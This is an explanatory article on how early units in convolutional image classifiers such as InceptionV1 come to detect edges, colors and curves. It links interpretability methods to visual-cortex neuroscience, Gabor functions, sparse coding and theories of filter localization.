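# Early vision neuron families in convolutional image classifiers

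## What an early-layer unit is and how researchers study one

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "Siberian husky". It works in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The first few layers respond to simple patterns, such as an edge at a certain angle, blue next to yellow, or fine texture beside a smooth surface. These responses develop during training, without anyone programming them in, as an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers it multiplies its inputs by) to reduce its errors on labelled photographs.

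Researchers use "unit", "neuron" and "channel" interchangeably for an element that responds to such patterns. In 2020 a team at OpenAI sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers of one network, InceptionV1, into families, which are sets of units that detect the same kind of pattern in different orientations, colors or sizes. In *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the project, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that most units have an understandable meaning and that the weights between them form readable algorithms. They conceded that the field was divided on this, and many researchers suspected that apparently meaningful units were misread.

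Researchers mainly ask three questions about these units. Why do edge and color units arise when training rewards only correct category labels? Are the families real divisions among the units, or groupings that people find convenient? And what can researchers learn from the units about how a network builds complex detectors out of simple ones?

### Convolution, ReLU and pooling

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across its input. At each position it multiplies every weight by the value underneath and adds up the products. It then adds a constant, the bias, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative results with zero.

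As an example, a 3×3 filter has −1, 0, 1 in every row and a bias of −3. It slides over strips of grayscale image three pixels high and five wide, where larger numbers mean brighter pixels. The filter fits in each strip at three positions, so each strip yields three numbers.

| Image strip | Weighted sums | With the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark left, bright right (every row 2, 2, 2, 8, 8) | 0, 18, 18 | −3, 15, 15 | 0, 15, 15 |
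| Bright left, dark right (every row 8, 8, 8, 2, 2) | 0, −18, −18 | −3, −21, −21 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Dark above, bright below (rows of 2s, 2s and 8s) | 0, 0, 0 | −3, −3, −3 | 0, 0, 0 |

The filter responds to a vertical edge but not to a horizontal one. It also responds to only one polarity, meaning one arrangement of dark and bright sides, because the reversed edge produces negative sums, which the ReLU sets to zero. To detect both arrangements, a network needs a second filter with the signs switched.

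A unit is one filter with its bias. The filter applies the same weights at every position, so the unit's output is a map of where its pattern occurs in the image. In the first layer, a filter for color photographs has three grids of weights, one each for red, green and blue. In later layers, a filter has one grid for each unit in the previous layer.

The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between positions. A stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height of the output map. Designers often pad the border of the input with zeros so that the filter does not shrink the map. In an example from Georgia Tech lecture slides, one ring of zeros lets a 3×3 filter turn a 7×7 input into a 7×7 output.

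Max pooling has no weights and passes on the largest value in a small window of each map. Pooling the outputs 0, 15, 15 gives 15, and the result is still 15 if the edge moves one pixel to either side. Pooling discards some information about exact position, and with a stride of 2 it also shrinks the map.

A 1×1 convolution's filter covers a single position but extends through all the maps of the previous layer, so it can combine different units at that position. For example, a new unit that gives a weight of 1 to both the dark-left edge unit described above and its sign-reversed partner outputs 15 for an edge of either polarity.

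As layers pile up, each unit draws on a larger part of the image, known as its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived its width for a single chain of layers:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. A 7×7 convolution has a receptive field 7 pixels wide. If it has a stride of 2 and a 3×3 pooling step follows, neighboring values in the convolution's output lie two pixels apart in the image, so the pooling window adds (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 pixels and the width grows to 11. Strides multiply, so receptive fields grow faster in later layers. If a network has parallel paths, the path with the largest receptive field determines the unit's receptive field size.

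The formula gives the maximum size of the receptive field. Pixels near the center influence a unit more than pixels at the edge because they reach it through more paths. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found that pixel influence follows a bell-shaped curve and that the effective receptive field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

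### InceptionV1

In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced the network now known as InceptionV1, which they entered in that year's ImageNet competition as GoogLeNet. The competition supplied about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Their winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image, and its top five guesses missed the right category for 6.67% of images. A single network using one crop per image, which is closer to what interpretability researchers study, had a top-five error of 10.07%.

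InceptionV1, a modest classifier by later standards, is useful for this research because it is small enough for a group to study its units one at a time. According to the online journal Distill, it has around 10,000 units. About a tenth of them are in the first five layers.

| Layer | Operation | Units | Widest receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 64 | 7 |
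| conv2d1 | 3×3 max pooling with stride 2, then 1×1 convolution | 64 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 192 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 3×3 max pooling with stride 2, then parallel branches | 256 | 59 |
| mixed3b | Parallel branches | 480 | 91 |
| Total | | 1,056 | |

The unit counts come from Szegedy and colleagues, who list conv2d1 as a preparatory step for conv2d2 rather than in its own row. The receptive fields follow from the formula above. The input image is 224 pixels wide, so even units in mixed3b draw on at most about two fifths of the image's width.

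The layers mixed3a and mixed3b each send their input through four parallel branches: a 1×1 convolution, a 1×1 followed by a 3×3, a 1×1 followed by a 5×5, and a 3×3 max pooling followed by a 1×1. Each layer then stacks the branches' outputs, which gives 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 units in mixed3a and 128 + 192 + 96 + 64 = 480 in mixed3b.

Training adjusted every filter in the network. Szegedy's team contrasted this with an earlier vision system, modelled on the primate visual cortex, whose designers had fixed the first filters by hand as Gabor filters. They also worried that the error signal would fade as it travelled back through 22 layers, so they attached two temporary classifiers to intermediate layers during training and removed them afterwards.

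### The Gabor function

Many first-layer filters in trained classifiers look like a short piece of a wave, with a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade out toward the rim. The Gabor function describes this shape. It multiplies a cosine wave by a Gaussian, the bell curve of statistics:

$$G(x,y) = a\,\exp\left(-\frac{\hat{x}^2 + \gamma^2\hat{y}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi\hat{x}}{\lambda} + \psi\right)$$

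$$\hat{x} = (x-x_0)\cos\theta + (y-y_0)\sin\theta, \qquad \hat{y} = -(x-x_0)\sin\theta + (y-y_0)\cos\theta$$

The point $(x_0, y_0)$ is the center of the pattern and $a$ is its strength. The angle $\theta$ gives the direction across the stripes, which sets their orientation, the direction in which they run. When $\theta = 0$, the stripes are vertical. The wavelength $\lambda$ is the distance from one bright stripe to the next. Its inverse, $1/\lambda$, is the spatial frequency in cycles per pixel, which is higher for finer stripes. The width of the bell curve, $\sigma$, determines how far the pattern extends before it fades, and a value of $\gamma$ below 1 stretches the pattern along the stripes.

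The last parameter, the phase $\psi$, shifts the stripes under the bell curve. At $\psi = 0$, a bright stripe sits in the middle with a darker one on each side, and the filter detects thin bright lines. At $\psi = -\pi/2$, the boundary between dark and bright falls in the middle, and the filter detects edges. Adding $\pi$ to the phase flips the sign of every weight, which reverses the filter's polarity. The 3×3 filter in the worked example is a crude Gabor filter with $\theta = 0$, $\lambda = 4$, $\psi = -\pi/2$ and a bell curve so wide that it barely affects the weights.

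*Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) uses filters with a $\sigma$ of 2.2 pixels and a $\lambda$ of 5.66 pixels, a spatial frequency of about 0.18 cycles per pixel. The bell curve drops to 14% of its peak at two $\sigma$ from the center, so the filter contains about one and a half cycles of the wave.

Researchers fit a Gabor function to a learned filter to describe the filter's appearance with numbers. *Gabor filter incorporated CNN for compression* (2021) uses a brute-force search that generates Gabor filters from a list of parameter values, including four orientations and four phases, and keeps the one closest to the learned filter. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) instead fits the parameters continuously, then sorts the filters by phase into "odd" (edge-like) and "even" (line-like). A search for the closest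 match returns a result even for a filter that looks nothing like a Gabor, so the size of the remaining error matters as much as the parameters.

### Four kinds of evidence about a unit

First-layer filters are easy to inspect, but deeper units take more work. Olah and colleagues list seven arguments that can support a claim about what a unit detects. These arguments rest on feature visualization, dataset examples, tuning curves and weights. A convenient test case is unit 379 in mixed3b, which responds to curves of one orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines this unit at length.

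Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's response, and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise that response. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization* that, without constraints, this produces fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. Researchers therefore constrain the process. They may penalize differences between neighboring pixels, though this also suppresses genuine edges, which is a drawback in early layers. Or they may shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes build up.

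The method separates causes from correlates, since whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the response. For unit 379, it produced curves every time, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a term that rewarded variety among the images. However, the method normally shows only what activates a unit most strongly, and a unit may behave differently at the weaker levels that make up most of its activity.

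Researchers fill that gap with dataset examples, running a large set of photographs through the network to see which ones excite the unit strongly, weakly or not at all. Unit 379 responded positively in just 11% of cases. Its strongest responses were to clear curves and its weak ones to flattened or tilted curves, while curves more than 45 degrees off its preferred orientation produced its most negative values before the ReLU. Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the responses. When the team weighted images by how strongly they excited the unit, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The team attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and misfires on noisy images. Labelling mistakes are a plausible part of the explanation, because many of the images marked as lacking a curve turned out on closer analysis to contain a faint one.

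Photographs can also suggest the wrong label for a unit. Many of the images that activated unit 379 most strongly were of clocks, so someone who saw only those images might have called it a clock detector.

A tuning curve plots a unit's response against one property of a stimulus while the experimenter holds the others fixed. It shows only the effect of the property that the experimenter chose to vary. Neuroscientists devised the method to study living neurons. Cammarata's team rotated photographs that excited one curve unit and found that as its response fell along a bell-shaped curve, the response of the unit with the next orientation rose. This shows that members of the family detect rotated versions of the same thing. The team also drew artificial curves with different orientations and curvatures. Some of these simple drawings excited the units by up to 24 standard deviations above the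 average response to photographs. The test also exposed a weakness, because barely perceptible changes to a drawing could move the response by several standard deviations.

The weights show how a unit computes its response. Activity in an earlier unit at a given relative position excites the later unit if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Each conv2d0 unit has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, which a researcher can display as a tiny color picture. A conv2d2 unit has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, and its inputs are other units, so nobody can interpret the weights without knowing what those units detect. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) therefore place a feature visualization of each input unit beside its weights, much as a programmer names the variables in decompiled code.

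To save computation, the 5×5 branch of InceptionV1's mixed3a layer first reduces 192 channels to 16 with a 1×1 convolution, which cuts the number of weights to about a tenth. These 16 channels tend to mix unrelated patterns, so researchers usually skip over them by multiplying the weights of the 1×1 and 5×5 convolutions together, which ignores the ReLU in between. Voss and colleagues note that this can hide a real connection when an earlier unit excites a later one in some contexts and inhibits it in others, because the two effects cancel in the product.

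Weights are the only evidence that is complete in principle, because together with the biases they determine the unit's response to every possible image. Neuroscientists have no equivalent, since a wiring diagram of a brain shows which neurons connect but not the strength or sign of the connections. In practice, researchers interpret the largest weights and leave out the many small ones, and Voss's team said they did not know how much the small ones matter. Researchers can test an interpretation by setting all the weights by hand to follow the supposed algorithm and comparing the result with the trained unit. Olah and colleagues reported that hand-set curve detectors came close to the originals.

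## Oriented filters in the visual cortex and in sparse coding, 1959–2011

Neurophysiologists found oriented filters in animals decades before anyone saw them in a trained classifier. By the 1950s they knew that a retinal ganglion cell, which carries signals out of the eye, has a round receptive field. Light in the center excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or vice versa. Cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the visual cortex, have the same layout, so neither kind of cell distinguishes a vertical line from a horizontal one.

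### Simple and complex cells

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel first tested the cat's visual cortex with the round spots that had worked in the retina, and got no response. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that in 1958, after they had been recording from one cell for hours, it "went off like a machine gun" as they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument. The edge of the glass had cast a thin moving shadow, and the cell was responding to a line at that angle, not to the dot.

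In *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from several hundred cells in 24 anesthetized cats and studied 45 of the cells closely, for two to nine hours each. They shone small spots of light on the retina and marked where the light raised or lowered a cell's firing rate. The excitatory and inhibitory regions lay side by side in long strips. One cell fired strongly when a vertical slit of light, 1 degree of visual angle wide and 8 degrees long, fell on the middle of its field. The same slit turned horizontal had no effect, and neither did a large spot that covered the whole field. Adding excitation and inhibition explains all three results, because the vertical slit covers only the excitatory strip, while the other two stimuli also cover the inhibitory flanks, which cancel the excitation. A convolutional filter with positive and negative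 weights sums its weighted inputs in the same way.

Three years later Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, sorted 303 cells into two groups. They called 233 of them simple, because a map made with small spots of light predicted, at least roughly, how the cell responded to other shapes. They called the other 70 complex, because such maps did not predict their responses. A complex cell also needs a line or edge at the right angle, but the exact position matters little. One responded to a vertical edge anywhere in a region about 16 degrees long. Which side of the edge was bright still mattered, because the cell fired when the light came on if the left side was bright, but only when the light went off if the right side was bright. Other complex cells responded both when a stimulus appeared and when it vanished.

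Hubel and Wiesel thought that most cells fell naturally into two groups, simple and complex, but they did not set up a rigid classification because new varieties kept appearing. They had studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and warned that some of these might have shown complex properties on closer study. Later laboratories classified cells numerically, by drifting a striped grating across the receptive field and comparing the part of the response that rises and falls with each passing stripe to the steady average. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, called a cell simple if the first exceeded the second. The ratio of the two can take any value, so the cutoff alone does not show that there are two separate kinds of cell.

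Hubel and Wiesel proposed a two-step hierarchy to explain both types. In the first step, several geniculate cells whose round excitatory centers lie in a row all excite one cortical cell. This gives the cortical cell a long excitatory strip, making it a simple cell. In the second step, several simple cells with the same orientation but slightly different positions all excite another cell. An edge at that orientation anywhere in the area they cover activates at least one of them, so the cell they excite is complex. It is as selective about orientation as its inputs but less selective about position, which Hubel and Wiesel saw as a possible step toward recognizing a shape wherever it appears.

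They had no direct evidence of this wiring and called the scheme tentative. Their indirect evidence was that simple and complex cells needed similar stimuli, and that cells that preferred the same orientation lay together in columns running down through the cortex, where they could easily connect.

### Gabor functions as a description of simple cells

A filter cannot measure both the position and the spatial frequency of a pattern with unlimited precision, because judging the spacing of stripes requires a stretch of image that contains some stripes. In one dimension the limit is

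$$\Delta x\,\Delta f \ge \frac{1}{4\pi}$$

where $\Delta x$ is the filter's spread in position and $\Delta f$ its spread in spatial frequency. Dennis Gabor had derived this for sound and other signals in 1946, and showed that a wave under a bell curve reaches the limit. In 1985 John Daugman extended the result to two dimensions, which brings in orientation as well. He also presented evidence that two-dimensional Gabor functions describe the receptive fields of simple cells well. (The exact optimum is a pair of functions, a cosine and a sine version under the same bell curve.)

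Judson Jones and Larry Palmer tested the description on cats in 1987. They mapped receptive fields with small spots of light. In *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987) also measured how 36 simple cells responded to drifting gratings, with orientations and spatial frequencies drawn from a 16×16 grid. Jones and Palmer then fitted a Gabor function to each cell's spatial map by least squares. The residual had no spatial structure, and they could not distinguish it statistically from random error, which is stronger evidence for the description than a best fit alone.

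Ringach repeated the measurements in macaques. He discarded 37 of 107 measurements, mostly because of possible eye movements, and fitted the remaining 70 cells. Gabor functions again fitted well, but the receptive fields were more varied than the neat stripes shown in textbooks. Many were nearly blobs, with weak orientation tuning. The phases clustered around the even (line-like) and odd (edge-like) forms, whereas earlier studies in cats had found them uniformly spread.

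### Efficient coding and the statistics of natural images

Daugman's theorem about filters holds regardless of what the images look like. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, objected that the theorem therefore cannot show that Gabor filters efficiently represent what an animal sees. He took up an idea of the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, now known as efficient coding. Neighboring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so pixel values are highly redundant. Barlow suggested that the visual system recodes the scene into the activity of a few reliable cells that do not duplicate one another.

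Which code achieves this depends on the images. If a picture is a few scattered dots, pixels are an efficient code because nearly all of them are zero. If it is a sum of ten sine waves, ten wave strengths describe it completely, while most of its pixels are nonzero.

Field photographed six scenes in England and Greece without buildings or roads, and measured their power spectra, which give the strength of the pattern at each spatial frequency. Power fell roughly as $1/f^2$. In a two-dimensional image there are more waves at higher frequencies, in proportion to $2\pi f$, so the total energy between $f$ and $2f$ is

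$$\int_{f}^{2f}\frac{k}{\nu^2}\,2\pi\nu\,d\nu = 2\pi k\ln 2$$

The result does not depend on the frequency $f$, so every octave, or doubling of frequency, holds the same energy. Filters that are enlarged copies of one another therefore each receive an equal share of that energy.

That result does not determine how wide a band of frequencies each filter should cover. Field coded the images with Gabor filters of different bandwidths and calculated how much of the total response came from the most active few percent. The share was highest at bandwidths of about 0.5 to 1.5 octaves, except possibly for one image. This range overlaps the 1 to 2 octaves typical of measured simple cells. Field did not consider six photographs a proof, and because he had assumed the Gabor shape from the start, his work did not show that it would emerge from the images themselves.

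### Why principal components are waves

Principal component analysis was the obvious method to try. It finds the pattern of weights whose output varies most across a set of images, then the next such pattern at right angles to the first, and so on. It uses only the covariance of each pair of pixels, a second-order statistic that measures how the two vary together.

Take a single row of $n$ pixels and join its ends into a ring, so that there is no border. An object may appear anywhere in a photograph, so the covariance of two pixels depends only on their separation $d$. Write it as $c(d)$. It is the same in both directions, so $c(d) = c(-d)$. A pattern $u$ is a principal component if multiplying it by the covariances returns the same pattern, scaled by a number $\mu$:

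$$\sum_d c(d)\,u(j+d) = \mu\,u(j)$$

Now try a cosine wave that fits a whole number of times into the ring, $u(j) = \cos(\omega j)$. The formula for the cosine of a sum gives

$$\sum_d c(d)\cos(\omega j+\omega d) = \cos(\omega j)\sum_d c(d)\cos(\omega d) - \sin(\omega j)\sum_d c(d)\sin(\omega d)$$

In the last sum, the term for $d$ cancels the term for $-d$, because the covariances are equal and the sines are opposite. The result is the original cosine wave multiplied by $\mu = \sum_d c(d)\cos(\omega d)$, which is the power of the images at that frequency. The same steps work for a sine wave. *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings* (Pandey, Pachitariu and colleagues, 2022) uses this decomposition to build model receptive fields with chosen frequencies. In two dimensions, the components are waves of every orientation, and each one fills the whole image.

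A mixture of waves with equal power is still a principal component. But a filter that fades out like a Gabor function needs a range of frequencies, and principal component analysis keeps these separate because their power differs in natural images. Rescaling every component to equal variance removes the differences, but then all sets of orthogonal filters, localized or not, satisfy the second-order statistics equally well.

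The power spectrum does not record how the waves in an image line up. At an edge, waves of many frequencies rise together. Shifting each wave in a photograph by a random amount destroys the edges but leaves the power spectrum unchanged. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) therefore argued that many important forms of image structure can only be described with statistics that involve more than two pixels at a time. When they computed the principal components of 8×8-pixel patches from natural scenes, the patterns were not localized and did not resemble a full set of simple cells.

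### Sparse coding and independent component analysis

In the same year, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, replaced the search for high variance with a search for descriptions that use few active elements. They modelled an image patch $I$ as a sum of learned patterns $\phi_i$, each multiplied by an activity $a_i$, and minimized

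$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \beta\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{s}\right)$$

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty and $s$ sets the scale on which an activity counts as large. One choice for the penalty function $S$ is the absolute value. With $s = 1$, activities of 2 and 0 give a penalty of 2, while activities of 1.41 and 1.41, which have the same sum of squares, give 2.83. The penalty therefore favors concentrating the activity in a few elements.

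Learning alternates between two steps. First, the algorithm keeps the patterns fixed and finds the activities that minimize $E$ for each patch. The better an element's pattern matches what the other elements leave unexplained, the more active the element becomes. Then the algorithm changes each pattern slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches. It also controls the size of the patterns, since otherwise it could reduce the penalty on activity by making the patterns larger and the activities smaller.

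After training on patches of natural scenes, the patterns became localized, oriented and selective for a band of spatial frequencies, like simple cells. An edge takes many waves to build but only one or two edge-shaped patterns, so edge-shaped patterns represent it more sparsely. No one had specified Gabor functions or edges in advance. The method also works with more patterns than the image has dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997) examined this case as a possible strategy of the cortex in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*.

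Independent component analysis gives a similar result. It also treats an image as a sum of patterns, but normally with as many patterns as dimensions and no reconstruction error. It looks for a matrix of filters $W$ that makes the outputs $Wx$ as statistically independent as possible, meaning that each output carries as little information as possible about the others. Independence is a stronger condition than zero covariance, which concerns only averages over pairs of outputs. *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) applied the method to natural scenes and obtained edge filters. Their outputs were sparser than those of filters from principal component analysis and from rescaling to equal variance.

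The learned filters only partly resembled real cells. When Ringach fitted Gabor functions to filters from both methods, most had more stripes than the macaque cells. The independent components almost all had the same shape, in different sizes and orientations, and neither method produced many of the blob-like fields common in the macaques. He thought it premature to reject the theories, because the learned shapes depend on the choice of images, how researchers prepare them and which algorithm they use. A 2007 network by Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer, which limits how many neurons are active at once, reproduced the variety of shapes.

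A second objection was that these models are biologically implausible, because changing one connection requires information about the receptive fields of many other, often distant, neurons. A real synapse probably has no access to that information. SAILnet, a 2011 model with spiking neurons, learned a realistic variety of receptive fields using only information available at each connection.

### The energy model of complex cells

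Sparse coding and independent component analysis account for simple cells. For complex cells, the standard model comes from work on motion perception that Edward Adelson and James Bergen published in 1985. It takes two Gabor filters with the same position, orientation and spatial frequency whose phases differ by 90 degrees, squares their outputs and adds them. If a grating with matching stripes has phase $\varphi$ relative to the filters, their outputs are $A\cos\varphi$ and $A\sin\varphi$, and

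$$(A\cos\varphi)^2 + (A\sin\varphi)^2 = A^2$$

Sliding the grating changes $\varphi$ but not the sum. Swapping light and dark reverses the sign of both outputs, but squaring them leaves the sum unchanged. The model therefore responds to an orientation regardless of exact position or polarity. It does not fit every cell that Hubel and Wiesel called complex, because the one with the 16-degree field distinguished polarity. Field used the square root of the same sum to measure local contrast in his photographs, and noted its similarity to complex cells.

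Adelson and Bergen chose their filter pairs by hand, but in 2000 Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer showed that such filters can be learned from natural images. Their method, independent subspace analysis, divides the filters into small groups and computes one number for each group, the square root of the summed squares of its outputs. It makes these numbers as independent as possible but allows filters within a group to be active together. After training, the filters in a group have similar orientations and frequencies but different phases, so the group behaves like a complex cell. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as a precedent for treating a group of directions, rather than a single direction, as the basic element of a neural network's representation.

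### The neocognitron

In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, a layered network for recognizing patterns based on the cortical hierarchy. It alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells, named after simple and complex cells. The S-cells are arranged in sheets, and those in one sheet apply the same weights at different positions, as a convolutional layer does. Each C-cell responds if any S-cell in a small neighborhood of one sheet is active, so it tolerates small shifts. The next S-layer detects combinations of C-cell outputs, and the sequence repeats until cells in the last layer respond to whole characters.

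Only the first pair of layers corresponded to Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells; the later layers extended the principle by conjecture. In simulations, the network distinguished simple digits even when Fukushima shifted or distorted them. It learned without category labels. The S-cell that responded most strongly to a pattern strengthened its active inputs, and the other cells in its sheet received the same new weights.

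## Why image classifiers learn oriented filters in their first layer, from 2012

Sparse coding learns edge-like filters because its objective favors sparse activity. A classifier is trained only to predict correct labels, so it was not obvious that it would learn similar filters. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a convolutional network that won that year's ImageNet competition with a top-five error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11×11 pixels in three colors, or 363 weights per filter. The weights started out random, but after training many of the filters were striped patches of various orientations and spatial frequencies, and others were colored blobs, most of them in one half of the layer. The striped filters resemble Gabor functions, and *GaborNet* (2019) builds its first layer from these functions,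 so that training adjusts only their parameters in that layer.

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus reported in 2013 that AlexNet's first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and that the stride of 4 caused sampling artifacts in the second layer. They cut the filters to 7×7 pixels and the stride to 2. They also noticed that a few filters came to dominate the layer during training, so they scaled down any filter whose weights grew past a fixed size. A single network's top-five error fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%.

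### Useful for any categories, but not always necessary

In 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues measured how much first-layer filters depend on the categories in the training set. They split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves, A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first *n* layers of network A, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the categories in B. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from network B. Copying one or two layers from A barely reduced accuracy, but copying more reduced it progressively. First-layer filters trained on one set of 500 categories therefore worked about as well for the other set.

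Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested whether training finds oriented filters because they are the best first step for recognizing objects. They froze the first layer at its random starting values and trained everything above it. The later layers compensated, so accuracy hardly changed in deep VGG-type networks (which use 3×3 filters throughout) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

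Yosinski's team had found the opposite on ImageNet, where accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers. Filter size probably explains much of the disagreement. A 3×3 filter on a color image has 27 inputs, and 64 random filters can preserve nearly all the information in them. AlexNet's 96 filters have 363 inputs each, so they must discard most of the patch, and it matters which part they keep. At least for small filters, usefulness cannot fully explain why training changes the first layer's random initial weights.

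### Which frequencies the filters prefer

Chowers and Weiss looked for the reason in the way gradient descent responds to the images. They described a whole layer by its energy profile, which gives its average sensitivity to each principal component of the image patches:

$$e_i^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k\cdot u_i)^2$$

Here $w_k$ is one of the $K$ filters and $u_i$ is a component. The components of natural images are approximately waves, so the profile shows which spatial frequencies the layer passes on. Profiles correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 between networks with different random starts, and at 0.80 to 0.92 between two designs, VGG and ResNet. All peaked at intermediate frequencies, whereas random filters have a flat profile.

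To explain the peak, they solved a much simpler network with one convolutional layer, no ReLU and an average over all positions. If the labels are uncorrelated with each component, then after $t$ steps with step size $\eta$ the profile is, apart from a remnant of the random start,

$$e_i \propto \frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of component $i$ in the images. Take three components with strengths 10, 1 and 0.1, for coarse, medium and fine patterns, and let $\eta = 0.001$ and $t = 1{,}000$. The formula gives 0.10, 0.63 and 0.10. Training has already finished with the coarse component, which needs only a small weight because it is so strong in the images. It has barely started on the fine one. With unlimited training the profile approaches $1/\lambda_i$, which is whitening, the rescaling of every component to equal variance.

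The formula fitted the profiles of real, nonlinear networks with correlations of 0.9 or more, and similar profiles appeared even when the labels were random. Two interventions provide stronger evidence than the fit alone. When Chowers and Weiss amplified one component in all the images, the learned profile changed as the formula predicted. When they defined categories by the strength of one component, which breaks the assumption about labels, networks trained on true and random labels no longer had similar profiles.

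However, an energy profile does not determine the shape of individual filters. Rotating the set of filters, so that each new filter is a mixture of the old ones, leaves every $e_i$ unchanged. A layer of stripes that fill the patch can have the same profile as a layer of small edge detectors, so the profile cannot explain why the filters are localized.

### Why the filters are localized

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, studied localization in a network without convolution. Each of its 100 hidden units connected to every pixel of a 28×28 image, so nothing in the design confined a unit to a small region. They made synthetic images by drawing smooth random patterns from a Gaussian distribution that treats all positions alike, then pushing each pixel toward one of two extremes, which produces sharp edges. The network learned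 to tell images with short-range correlations from images with long-range ones, reaching over 98% accuracy. About half of the units ended up with weights concentrated in one small region, while the other half had wave-like weights across the whole image.

They then repeated the training on Gaussian images with exactly the same covariances but no sharp edges. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no unit became localized. To measure this, they used the inverse participation ratio,

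$$\mathrm{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

which is 1 if a single weight is nonzero and $1/D$ if all $D$ weights have equal size. The covariances were identical, so the difference must come from statistics that involve more than two pixels at a time. An analysis of a single unit points to four-pixel statistics. One part of the weight update depends only on covariances and favors waves, for the same reason that principal components are waves. A second part multiplies three weights together with the four-pixel statistics, and it vanishes for Gaussian images. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted the second part from the equations, the localized weights disappeared.

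Only some departures from a Gaussian distribution have this effect. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derived a condition on the excess kurtosis of the pixel values, which is the average fourth power of the standardized values, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, −2 for pixels that are always fully dark or fully bright, and positive if most pixels are near average and a few are extreme. In their model, sufficiently negative kurtosis makes large weights grow more than proportionally, so the region whose weights start slightly larger outgrows the rest. Positive kurtosis has the opposite effect, and the weights form waves. In simulations with 30 random starts, localization closely followed the sign of the kurtosis. For one type of data, their equations also correctly predicted where the peak would form in 26 of 28 runs.

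This result complicates the comparison with independent component analysis, which seeks outputs that are as far from Gaussian as possible. On data with a pixel kurtosis of 7.66, independent component analysis still produced localized filters, although the theory predicts waves for a network trained on labels with such pixels. The two methods can therefore learn similar filters in different ways. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, see a closer link between the methods. They tracked three convolutional networks during training on ImageNet and found that the kurtosis of the first-layer outputs rose sharply just as the Gabor-like filters formed. The timing suggests a connection, but Lufkin and colleagues constructed data for which a unit's output has infinite kurtosis and its weights are still a plain wave, so high output kurtosis does not by itself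 produce localization.

Ricci and colleagues also asked how much data such learning needs. They hid one non-Gaussian direction among $d$ dimensions of Gaussian noise. To find it, FastICA, the most common algorithm for independent component analysis, needs a number of samples that grows as $d^4$. Stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train classifiers, can find it with a number that grows as $d^2$ if its objective is suitably smoothed. FastICA did better on ImageNet patches than the $d^4$ scaling suggests, which they attribute to photographs being strongly non-Gaussian.

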